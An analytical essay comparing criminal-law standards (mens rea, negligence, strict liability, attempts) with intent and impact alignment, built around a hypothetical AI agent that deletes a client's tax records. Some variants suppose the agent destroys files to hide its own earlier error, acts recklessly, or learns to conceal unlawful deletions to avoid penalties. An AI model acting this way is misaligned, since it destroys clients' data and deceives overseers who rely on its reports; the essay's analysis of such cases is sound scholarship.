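# Mens rea, strict liability and whether to judge AI by intent or by outcome

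## Intent and outcome as standards of judgment in law and in AI alignment

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a criminal offence requires, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Strict liability is liability for a harm or a prohibited act without proof of intent or carelessness. Legal systems commonly use both. A prosecutor who charges murder must prove the defendant's state of mind, while a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone may owe damages even if no one there was careless or meant any harm. Negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, falls between the two.

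Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, work with a similar pair of standards. A system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, whether or not it succeeds. It is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, whatever it is trying to do. Anyone judging an AI system or its developer therefore faces a choice much like the one legislators face when they define an offence.

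### Intent alignment and impact alignment

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By the time of an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling this property "intent alignment" rather than just "alignment".

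Christiano's model of alignment is a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the principal, H, would mind. None of these errors makes the assistant less aligned, because "aligned" describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, a shopper who goes out to buy apples because they believe H likes them is still aligned, even though H prefers oranges. The shopper has to be trying to do what H wants, but can be mistaken about what that is.

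Christiano chose this narrow definition because broader ones include problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need different techniques. Under his definition, a system that has good motives but badly misunderstands its principal still counts as aligned, even though it can do as much damage as a hostile one. He also conceded that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. He thought it was a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not therefore try to maximise it.

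In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed definitions that connect intent to results. He called an agent impact aligned if it takes no action that people would judge bad or dangerous. His definition of intent alignment uses the agent's behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from watching the agent. An agent is intent aligned if a version of it that pursued this goal without mistakes would be impact aligned.

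Real agents do make mistakes, so Hubinger needed a further property to get from intent to impact. He called it capability robustness: the agent performs well on its behavioural objective even in deployment, on inputs unlike those it met in training. The relation is then

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment.

An agent can be impact aligned without being intent aligned. It may have a bad goal but do nothing bad because it lacks the skill or the opportunity.

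The weak point is the word "well". A brilliant AI researcher might mean to build a safe system and unwittingly build a dangerous one. Christiano himself lists building an unaligned AI by accident among the mistakes that an aligned assistant might make. It is hard to say in what ordinary sense this researcher lacked capability. If every bad result counts as a lapse in capability, the implication is true by definition and is of little use to a developer. The division between alignment and capability works better for everyday failures. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT for a compound that cures every cancer. The system understands the request, tries and fails, and Boeglin classes this as a failure of capability rather than of alignment.

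### The guilty mind, negligence and strict liability

Criminal offences normally have two parts, a prohibited act (actus reus) and a culpable state of mind (mens rea). American lawyers take their vocabulary for mens rea largely from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, names the same four states of mind.

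The act has to be voluntary, which rules out reflexes and movements during sleep. The *Model Penal Code* then defines four mental states, from most to least culpable. A person acts purposely as to a result when he consciously aims to cause it. He acts knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not, and his failure to see it grossly departs from the care a reasonable person would take.

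The Code attaches a mental state to each element of an offence separately, so a person can perform an act on purpose and be negligent about its result. Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor has to prove at least recklessness. An honest mistake is a defence if the defendant therefore lacked the required mental state. The rule on mistakes is the closest criminal law comes to intent alignment, because the shopper with the wrong fruit has made the sort of mistake that defeats an accusation of bad purpose.

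*Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, an article in the California Law Review, disputes that intentional harm always deserves more punishment than reckless harm. It argues that someone who harms on purpose but reluctantly may show more concern for the victim than a callous person who is only reckless.

Negligence is listed as a mental state alongside purpose, knowledge and recklessness, but unlike them it describes something absent from the defendant's mind. To find it, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. In tort law, the law of civil claims for damages, this comparison is the whole test, and an ordinary lapse of care is enough, even if it is not a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. A claimant must have suffered some harm, but a driver who took every reasonable precaution and still crashed was not negligent.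 *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) stresses that courts judge negligence *ex ante*, on what was knowable at the time, and not by how things turned out.

A legislator can therefore choose from at least three standards, but the alignment contrast between intent and outcome leaves out the middle one, negligence. The closest equivalent in the alignment literature is the distinction between outcome and execution in *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum 2025). For example, Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and it does. The outcome is what he wanted, but the execution is unacceptable if the assistant bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager. Judging execution, like judging negligence, means judging conduct. However, it applies more readily to forbidden means, such as threats, than to carelessness.

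Strict liability applies regardless of a person's state of mind or how careful they were. The standard example, used in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), is a manufacturer's liability for physical harm from a defective product, whatever the manufacturer intended. In criminal law, the Code confines strict liability to minor offences called violations and to other statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) bases strict liability on a person's having created a source of danger that he can control, rather than on harm alone, and lists ultrahazardous activities, defective products, animals and motor vehicles among the cases that various countries treat this way. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues that a farmer pays for damage by his livestock regardless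 of intent, and that a similar rule for whoever deploys an AI system would make it unnecessary to inquire into the system's intent.

### One deletion under each standard

Suppose an accounting firm runs an AI agent on its file server and tells it to free disk space. The agent deletes a large folder containing a client's tax records, and nobody can restore them.

The instruction, the deletion and the loss are the same in each version below. The agent always deletes the folder on purpose, and only its attitude to the loss varies. Applying the mental states requires describing the agent as if it were a human clerk, though whether AI systems have intentions is disputed. Boeglin notes that nobody can prosecute an AI system and that it probably cannot have mens rea, so the labels show how the law would classify a clerk who did the same thing.

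The folder also contains traces of a bookkeeping error that the agent made on an earlier job, and the agent's purpose is to destroy them along with the client's records so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. The firm does not want this, so the agent is not intent aligned. If the firm's owner instead fears an audit and asks the agent to destroy the records, the agent's purpose is just as guilty, but the agent is now trying to do what its principal wants and is therefore aligned on Christiano's definition. Criminal lawyers measure a state of mind against the harm that the statute forbids, while alignment researchers who use the intent standard measure it against the principal's wishes, which may be criminal.

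In the knowledge case, the agent has nothing to hide. It looks for a backup, finds none, and is practically certain that the records will be lost for good, but deletes the folder because it is the biggest one on the disk. A clerk who did this would have destroyed the records knowingly. Whether the agent is intent aligned depends on what it believes the firm wants. If it recognises that the firm would object, but goes ahead because the instruction literally covers the folder, it is not trying to do what the firm wants. If it sincerely believes that the firm has finished with the records, it is intent aligned but mistaken, like an agent that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

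*Recklessness.* The agent notices that last night's backup may have failed. A check would take a few seconds. It skips the check because it wants to finish, and the backup had in fact failed. Christiano expects an aligned system to do what its principal wants about asking questions too, weighing how much the decision matters and how annoying an interruption would be. An agent that puts speed ahead of records it knows the firm values fails that test. One that weighed the matter honestly and misjudged it passes, although a court might still call the same choice reckless. (If the agent thought it highly probable that there was no backup, the Code would treat it as knowing that fact, unless it actually believed there was one.)

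In the negligence case, the agent never considers that the folder might matter, although the file names include the client's name and the current tax year, and any careful clerk would have stopped to look. The agent is careless, but it is still intent aligned because it is trying to help.

In the no-fault case, the agent reads in the backup log that the copy is complete. It opens several of the copied files and finds them sound, but an undetectable hardware fault has ruined the rest. None of the mental states on the list fits, and a reasonable clerk would not have done more.

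The following table gives the verdicts. The third column assumes a statute that forbids destroying another person's records and does not specify a state of mind. The last column assumes that strict liability applies, although it often does not apply to lost data.

| Attitude to the loss | Intent aligned? | Guilty under the silent statute? | Reasonable care? | Impact aligned? | Strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
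| Purpose | No, unless the firm wanted the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | No, if it saw that the firm would object | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Recklessness | No, if it put speed before the firm's wishes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No fault | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on hindsight | Yes |

Intent alignment and a statute that specifies no mental state give roughly the same answers here, since both draw the line between recklessness and negligence. They differ when the principal wants the harm, or when the agent is honestly wrong about what the principal would accept. The negligence standard draws the line one row lower, below negligence.

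The entry for impact alignment in the last row is uncertain because of how the term is defined. People who judge the deletion by what the agent could have known would not call it a bad action, while people who judge it by the lost records might. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects to the second approach. Unless someone sets the target before the event, almost any harmful result can later be called a departure from what the user intended, and nobody can say how far into the future consequences should count. A firm that adopts an outcome standard for its agents would do well to settle both the target and the time period beforehand. Strict liability does not require deciding what the agent could have foreseen, since the loss and the terms of the rule decide the case.

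### Two limits of the parallel

Few authors have directly compared the vocabularies of law and AI alignment. *The Alignment Mistake* (Slee, 2025) comes close, drawing on a talk by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez. On this account, lawyers sort cases into a small number of boxes. One is negligence, where the question is whether you did what you should have done. Another is strict liability, which covers activities such as making explosives and holds you responsible for the outcome regardless. Technology companies tend to ask for a new box, where the precedents attached to the old ones no longer bind them. Slee's examples include social media firms, which grouped journalism, advertising and gossip together as "content", and he regards "alignment" as the latest new box.

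Slee places alignment as a whole outside the legal categories, rather than matching intent alignment with mens rea and impact alignment with strict liability. He thinks creating a separate category for it is probably a mistake. His objection is strong when a company cites its alignment work as a reason it should not be liable. It is weaker against alignment as an engineering target, which can coexist with liability rules just as a specification for brakes coexists with the rule on who pays for a crash.

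The first limit of the parallel is that courts assign consequences after an event, while alignment researchers want a property that developers can build into a system and that predicts its behaviour, including on jobs nobody has given it yet. In court, the evidence concerns one act, and the judge has to settle on a penalty or a sum of damages. In Baum's definitions, a system's degree of alignment depends on the proportion of its behaviour, across the relevant contexts, that is consistent with a chosen standard. One deleted folder can be enough for a conviction yet barely change that proportion. Similarly, finding the agent blameless for one deletion is weak evidence about how often it will skip the backup check in future.

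The contrast is not absolute, since the prospect of a lawsuit changes how people behave beforehand. Boeglin argues that law can also help developers build aligned systems. He thinks earlier writers mostly treated law as an umpire that calls foul when a system turns out to be badly aligned. He would rather use it as a coach, a body of worked solutions from which AI systems can learn. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already limits an agent's authority to what the agent can reasonably infer that the principal wants. An AI agent that had learned to apply that rule would have had grounds to ask the firm before it touched a folder of current tax records. Boeglin's proposal uses the content of legal rules to train AI systems, which is still a different task from holding anyone liable.

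The second limit is that an AI case has at least two possible defendants, the system and its developer, and often a third, the firm that deploys the system. When several people share in a wrong, a court examines each defendant's state of mind separately, and in an AI case those states of mind may differ. In the no-fault version, suppose the developer's testers had watched the agent delete originals after sampling corrupted backups, and the developer released it anyway without a warning. The agent would still have done what a reasonable clerk would do, but the developer would arguably have been reckless. In the purpose version, the developer may have taken every precaution known to the field. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the same problem of whether to evaluate the person's mental state or the model's, and by what criteria, when someone tries to escape responsibility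 by handing a controversial decision to an AI system.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the people who design, deploy and use AI are the responsible parties. They say current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depended on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. They would hold these people to an objective standard, either reasonable care or strict liability. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, still judges by intent, but looks for it in five layers of human decisions: the choice of a training objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt and later monitoring. In the case of the deleted records, this would mean examining how the developer trained the agent to treat files it had not created, what permissions the firm gave it on the server, and how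 the employee worded the instruction. Hilbert grants that people rarely intend the harmful output itself. He assesses the intent behind a design decision by how specific it was and how foreseeable the decision's effects were, which is much closer to a test of negligence than of a guilty mind.

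## Deciding what the judgment is for: why criminal law usually requires a guilty mind

Whether anyone needs to establish intent in the deleted tax records case depends on what the judgment is for. The client wants money for its loss, and that money is worth the same whether the agent was malicious or unlucky. A prosecutor who wants someone condemned as a criminal has to show that the person deserves it. An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion has to know why this one happened, but doesn't need to blame anyone.

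The client wants compensation, the prosecutor wants condemnation and the engineer wants prevention. A fourth purpose is deterrence, which works by threatening people in advance. Civil courts handle most compensation, and they can order payment without calling the payer a wrongdoer. Criminal courts pursue the other purposes together, although a rule that serves one may hinder another.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed this conflict in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) by separating the question of what general aim justifies a system of punishment from the question of whom the state may punish. Someone can answer the first with "preventing crime" and still answer the second with "only people who broke the law with a guilty mind". Abbott and Sarch report that most theorists now accept some mixture of this kind in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which examines whether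 criminal law could apply to AI systems themselves. Abbott and Sarch would approve a punishment only if it does enough good, respects limits such as desert, and has no better alternative.

### Desert, fair opportunity and the meaning of a conviction

In December 1948, a Michigan scrap collector named Morissette went deer hunting on an Air Force practice range and got no deer. To cover the cost of the trip, he loaded three tons of rusting bomb casings onto his truck in broad daylight, flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84. He told investigators he thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let his lawyer argue this to the jury, reasoning that the law required only an intent to take the casings, which Morissette had. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine.

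In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction for converting government property. It held that the statute required the taker to know he was violating someone's rights, even though Congress had not spelled this out. Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, thought the link between guilt and intention was nearly as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to". Instinct alone does not justify the requirement, though, and some of the reasons philosophers have given for it apply to AI better than others.

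The most familiar reason is desert, the principle that no one should be punished more than they deserve. If Morissette honestly believed the casings were rubbish, he was not a thief, and punishing him as one would violate that principle. Abbott and Sarch illustrate this limit with jaywalkers, whom it would be wrong to execute even if doing so saved lives by making people cross more carefully. One defence of the limit, which goes back to Kant, is that punishing an innocent person for the public's benefit uses him merely as a means.

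An AI system probably does not have this protection. Abbott and Sarch assume that current systems have no experiences and no morally relevant interests. If so, punishing one more than it deserves does it no injustice. They add that this would change if AI systems were conscious or could feel pain. But the same assumption removes the retributive case for punishing the system, because it cannot deserve punishment. The developer's engineers and managers, by contrast, have the same claim as Morissette not to suffer for a harm they neither intended nor risked.

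Hart based the requirement of a guilty mind on fairness rather than desert. He thought the state should punish only people who were able to obey the law and had a fair opportunity to do so. He compared excuses in criminal law with the rules that let a mistake invalidate a contract or a will. Both make legal consequences depend on what people choose. Because the law excuses accidents and honest mistakes, people who decide to obey it can plan their lives with reasonable confidence that they will stay out of prison, which would otherwise depend partly on luck.

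An AI agent has no such life to plan, and if its operator shuts it down without warning, this disrupts the plans of the people who relied on it. The argument is strong for a developer, especially when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers who each contribute code to a self-driving car. Their code interacts in a way that neither could reasonably have predicted, and the car starts deliberately hitting people who wear striped shirts. Neither programmer could have avoided this by taking care, but only by not writing software for cars.

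A third reason is that a conviction publicly condemns the person convicted. Abbott and Sarch quote the philosopher Antony Duff, who objects to strict criminal liability because innocent people "are unjustly portrayed and censured as wrongdoers". On this view, a court that convicts Morissette of stealing makes a false public statement about him, even if it fines him only one dollar. So does a court that convicts a developer whose product did harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. An AI system has no reputation to defend, but Abbott and Sarch think that convicting machines without fault could dilute the meaning of convictions in general.

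The last reason also applies outside the courtroom. An evaluator who calls a model "deceptive" or "malicious" is making a claim about its aims and needs evidence of them, but to call it "unsafe for use on file servers" the evaluator needs only evidence of what it does there.

### Offences without a guilty mind in American law

Courts nevertheless convict people of some offences without proof of mens rea. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette* opinion, Jackson traced the practice to the nineteenth century. In 1846 an English court held a man liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no cause to suspect the adulteration. One judge admitted that an innocent man might suffer, but thought that officers could very rarely prove knowledge. Three years later a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that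 the buyer was one. Convictions for selling adulterated milk followed in Massachusetts.

Jackson connected these "public welfare offences" with industry, faster traffic, crowded cities and the wide distribution of food and drugs, which let one person's neglect injure many others. Bad milk does the same harm whatever the seller was thinking, and the seller can usually prevent it by taking the care society might reasonably expect. Jackson also observed that penalties were usually small and that a conviction did little damage to a person's reputation.

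The American cases did not always fit that description. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the defendants were charged with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form that a federal act required, an offense punishable by up to five years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the indictment even though it did not allege that they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the possible injustice to an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers.

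*United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) extended this approach to a manager. Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged manufacturers' drugs and shipped them under its own label, and some shipments were misbranded or adulterated. The jury convicted him although it could not agree about the company, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that such a law puts the burden on a person who may be "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

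The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) was much less directly involved in the violation. Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. He checked with subordinates, who told him that the responsible vice-president was taking corrective action, but the inspectors found rodents again when they returned. Park was fined a total of $250, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. But the Court said that prosecutors must show that the defendant had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation. It also allowed the defence that he had been powerless to do so, which means that even in this case the law kept part of Hart's requirement that people have a fair opportunity to obey it.

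A similar rule would fit an AI developer's executive who can stop a release, though it is less clear what "powerless" would mean. Ways to get rats out of a warehouse are well known, but the executive may know that an agent sometimes deletes files without knowing how to train it to stop. The executive can still withhold the agent from sale. If judges count that as a way of preventing the harm, the defence that an executive was powerless before a release will rarely succeed.

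In *Morissette*, the Supreme Court refused to extend strict liability to theft. The government argued that *Balint* allowed the conviction because Congress had not mentioned intent in the relevant part of the statute. Jackson replied that theft was different because judges had required intent for it long before statutes covered it, the penalty was high, and a conviction brought disgrace. Congress could abolish the requirement, but the Court would not infer from Congress's silence that it had done so.

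Four decades later, in *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar presumption to a modern regulatory statute. Police had found a rifle in Staples's home that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. Staples, who faced up to ten years in prison, said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. Earlier cases had dispensed with mens rea where the defendant at least knew he was dealing with something dangerous enough to alert him to "the probability of strict regulation", such as hand grenades in a 1971 case. Millions of Americans lawfully own ordinary rifles, so owning one gives no such warning.

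On this reasoning, strict criminal liability for AI would depend partly on what the defendant knew about the kind of system involved. A developer whose own tests show that a model can break into computer networks knows it has something closer to a grenade. An accounting firm that buys the same model as a bookkeeping assistant may reasonably think it has bought ordinary office software.

### Strict liability with and without a defence of due diligence

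The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom defended strict liability offences in "Strict Liability in the Criminal Law" (1960). He thought critics had dismissed their deterrent effect too quickly. A trader who knows that no excuse will help may take more care than one who expects to avoid conviction with a plausible story about precautions. People who doubt they can meet the standard may also stay out of the business, which legislators may want if the activity is dangerous. Wasserstrom also denied that everyone convicted under such a law is innocent in the same way as a stranger the police pick at random, because the defendant chose to enter a regulated activity and could have known the terms.

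Justice Brian Dickson made the opposing argument in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company filled in a site that contained freshwater springs and piled the waste into a steep mound within twenty feet of a creek, polluting the creek. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors also charged the city. Lower-court judges disagreed about whether the city's state of mind mattered.

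Dickson found no evidence that liability without any excuse makes people more careful. Someone who already takes every reasonable precaution may see no point in taking more if care is no defence. A conviction may instead make that person cynical about the law. Dickson also doubted that proving fault wastes the courts' time, since judges hear evidence of the defendant's precautions anyway at sentencing. And fines that had once been $20 or $25 now ran to thousands of dollars, and a second offence could lead to prison.

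Dickson's question about the careful trader answers Wasserstrom's first argument well but barely addresses the second. A rule that does not improve the conduct of people already in a business can still keep others out. For AI agents this may be the more important effect, because a developer that cannot predict how its agent will behave can delay the release. Neither Wasserstrom nor Dickson could settle by argument whether strict liability would mostly discourage reckless developers or cautious ones, because that is an empirical question.

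The Supreme Court of Canada then recognised three classes of offence.

| Class | What the prosecution must prove | What excuses the defendant | Where it normally applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mens rea | The act, and intention, knowledge or recklessness | A reasonable doubt about any of these | True crimes |
| Strict liability | The act | Proof of reasonable care, or of a reasonable mistake about the facts | Public welfare offences |
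| Absolute liability | The act | No evidence of care or innocence | Offences where the legislature has clearly chosen it |

The terms can mislead, since what American lawyers call strict liability is close to Canada's absolute liability. Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* describes the Canadian strict liability offence as a middle ground. It allows a defence of due diligence, but the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities that they took all reasonable care, rather than just raise a doubt. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*, the Court put the pollution offence in this class and ordered a new trial so that the city could try to show that it had supervised its contractor properly.

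Dickson shifted the burden of proof because prosecutors in regulatory cases can rarely prove a wrongful intention. The same reason applies well to AI developers. The test results, incident reports and messages about whether to release a model are on the developer's computers, and an outsider may not know what to ask for. In the case of the deleted records, the client could quickly prove the deletion. Under a due diligence rule, the developer would then have to show how it had tested the agent on irreplaceable files, which would give it a useful incentive to keep proper records of those tests.

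The Supreme Court of Canada set a firmer limit on absolute liability in *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985). British Columbia had made it an offence to drive with a suspended licence, with a minimum of seven days in jail, even for drivers who did not know about the suspension. The court held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violated the constitutional guarantee of liberty. Its ruling limits what a legislature may enact, whereas *Morissette* and *Staples* govern how judges read a statute that does not mention intent, and Congress can override them by writing more clearly. Applied to AI, the Canadian ruling would allow a legislature to fine a developer for a prohibited release regardless of fault, but not to imprison an engineer on the same terms.

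### Wootton's proposal and Hart's reply

The social scientist and magistrate Barbara Wootton argued in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963) that if courts exist to prevent harmful acts, it makes no sense for them to ignore such acts when the person lacked a guilty mind. A careless driver can kill someone just as a murderous one can, and may do it again. She regarded strict liability offences as a sensible development and wanted to extend strict liability to crime generally.

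Wootton still gave the state of mind a role, but only after conviction. A court would first decide whether the defendant had done the forbidden act, then ask why, in order to choose the measure most likely to prevent a repetition. A driver who misjudges distances may need lessons or the loss of a licence, while one who uses a car as a weapon needs a different measure. A conviction would no longer imply wickedness, and the line between punishment and medical treatment would gradually disappear.

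Hart replied that Wootton's scheme would take away much of people's control over their own lives. Under the present law, someone who knocks a stranger over by accident can usually explain and go home. Under her scheme, every such collision would in principle be an offence, and the police and courts would have to decide what to do about the person who caused it. Officials would gain discretion, and nobody could rely on good intentions to avoid their intervention. Hart added that some offences, such as attempts, make little sense without intention. He also thought the law should reflect how people ordinarily treat each other. We resent a blow differently when we know it was deliberate, and a law that ignored the difference would treat us only as causes of harm.

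Most of these objections are unpersuasive when the defendant is a machine. An AI agent has no private life for an investigation to disrupt and no liberty to lose through an open-ended order. Its operator can examine every deletion, however innocent, without treating the agent unfairly. There is also no tradition of mutual respect between persons for the procedure to damage, unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own.

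Wootton's second stage also resembles what an engineer would do. If the accounting firm's agent destroyed the records to hide its earlier error, the developer should probably withdraw it and look for similar behaviour in other tasks. If it skipped the backup check to save time, better training on serious mistakes and a rule that blocks permanent deletion might be enough. If the hardware failed undetectably, the agent needs no correction, but the firm needs a better backup system. A developer that recorded only the loss would not know which repair to make, so a preventive approach still uses intent to choose the remedy, whereas criminal law uses it to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

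Developers can go further than Wootton imagined by running the same agent many times in copies of the same situation to find out how often it repeats the act. They also have to apply the remedy to every copy in use, because the copy that deleted the records may be no more dangerous than the thousands that have not yet encountered such a folder.

Action against an AI system can, however, also affect the people around it. An investigation of the system may reveal the instructions an employee gave it, and an order to switch it off may halt the firm's business. Abbott and Sarch warn that a legal system would become disturbingly invasive if prosecutors responded to every AI harm by searching the developer's organisation for some tiny lapse. Hart's objections therefore apply again once officials turn from the system to the people around it. It seems best to use Wootton's procedure to decide what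 to do with the AI system, and to keep mens rea to decide whether anyone is a criminal.

### Whether to punish the AI system itself

Abbott and Sarch nevertheless take the idea of convicting the machine seriously. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin online each week for an art project. After it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Prosecutors could in principle have charged the people who paid for the purchases, so they did not need to charge the program.

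The strongest case for one is what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime, in which an AI system does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable human was criminally at fault. In their example, Harvard uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. They also weren't already committing a crime, as a burglar who unexpectedly causes a death would be.

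Destroying an AI program as punishment would cost its owner money, and the prospect of that loss could make owners and developers more careful, though it would not deter other programs. A conviction might also give victims the satisfaction of hearing a court condemn what happened to them. People readily attribute minds to machines, and the law might lose legitimacy if it never condemned a system that the public considered guilty.

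Abbott and Sarch are themselves wary of the argument from satisfaction. They point out that popularity does not make an unjust demand for revenge just. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed work in psychology, law and human-robot interaction and concluded that researchers still poorly understand what would satisfy people. They fear a "satisfaction gap" between what the public expects and what the law does, whether or not the law punishes AI.

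The obvious objection to convicting a program is that it has no guilty mind. Courts get round a similar problem with companies by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, but in a Hard AI Crime no person involved has a guilty mind to attribute. Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI systems, but a program might still be incapable of the voluntary act that every crime requires. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a statute could get round this too, by imposing a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms and treating a breach as a failure to act. They also sketch tests a court might use to find purpose or knowledge in a system directly, though they consider these far from ready for use.

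Another objection is that nothing a court did to a program would amount to punishment. Hart's definition of punishment requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch reply that the word "normally" lets the definition cover an offender who wants to go to prison, as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik did. The comparison is not very convincing, because Breivik had wishes that a sentence could satisfy or frustrate, and Abbott and Sarch assume that a program has none. Their fallback argument, that a court might still convict a program even if it cannot punish one, is better.

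In the end, Abbott and Sarch reject the proposal because of its drawbacks. A court can convict only a legal person, so legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons. This status might carry only duties at first, but rights could follow, as they think has happened with corporations. It would also encourage people to think of machines as human and trust them too much. In 2019, they also knew of no evidence that Hard AI Crimes were common.

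They prefer smaller changes, mainly expanding civil liability and creating new offences for people who use AI maliciously or recklessly or who fail to test and monitor it responsibly. They reject strict criminal liability for developers generally, arguing that it would punish the innocent. They also argue that if it were a crime to build systems that foreseeably carry some risk of serious harm, most of the internet's early developers would have been guilty.

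Another of their suggestions fits awkwardly with this. Anyone who creates or uses an AI system might have to register a "Responsible Person", whom the state could punish for a Hard AI Crime, perhaps without proof of fault. If people take on this role voluntarily and know the terms, the scheme partly meets Hart's demand for a fair opportunity to avoid punishment. But it does not answer Duff's objection, because the court would still be condemning someone as a criminal for a harm that, by definition, was not any person's crime.

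If an AI system can neither deserve punishment nor fear it, retribution against it has no point. Deterrence still works on owners and developers through their losses, but a civil judgment or a regulator's order can impose those losses without convicting the machine. A language model can read a statute and follow it as it might follow any other instruction. Adding a penalty gives it no further reason to comply unless its training has made it act to avoid penalties, and a system trained that way might hide an unlawful deletion instead of refraining from it. Abbott and Sarch think that programming an AI system in advance to obey the law is likely to work better than making it respond to convictions.

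An operator can prevent further harm whether or not the agent deserves punishment or fears it. The operator can switch the agent off, take away its permission to delete files, or send it back for retraining, as readily after an innocent accident as after sabotage. Condemnation still makes sense for a person who built or used the agent with a guilty mind. The client can claim compensation even if nobody had a guilty mind, but needs to find someone who can pay, because the agent has no money.

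## Judging accidents and failed attempts, where intent and outcome disagree

If the client's tax records had survived, the client would have had no loss to claim for, even if the agent had tried to destroy them. The developer would still have wanted to know what the agent was trying to do. Judging by intent and judging by outcome lead to different verdicts when a malicious agent fails or a well-meaning one does damage, and to the same verdict otherwise.

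| | The records are lost | The records survive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent means to destroy them | Completed wrong: it deletes the folder to hide its earlier error | Harmless attempt: it deletes the folder to hide its error, but the firm has a second backup that the agent didn't know about |
| The agent means no harm | Harmful accident: it checks the backup, but an undetectable fault has ruined the copy | Ordinary success: it checks the backup, and the copy is sound |

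Someone who judges by outcome condemns a harmful accident and ignores a failed attempt, while someone who judges by intent does the opposite. Recklessness doesn't fit well into either category, because an agent that skips a backup check isn't trying to lose records but accepts the risk of losing them.

Both the law and ordinary opinion mostly judge accidents by intent. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalties are minimal. If he had aimed at his partner, everyone would agree that he deserved punishment. Legislators disagree among themselves about how to judge failed attempts, and so do philosophers.

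### How criminal law grades attempts

Courts had no general offence of attempt until 1784, according to *§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of a treatise on criminal law. At first they treated every attempt, even attempted murder, as a misdemeanour.

The *Model Penal Code* went much further. For most offences, it grades an attempt at the same level as the completed crime. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, from the same treatise, calls this approach "subjectivist" because it depends on the defendant's state of mind rather than on the harm. The aim is to reach people who have "manifested a propensity to engage in dangerous criminal activity", and a gunman who misses has shown that propensity as clearly as one who hits. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) similarly gives an attempt the same class and grade as the most serious offence attempted. The commentary names murder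 as the one exception, because it carries a special sentence.

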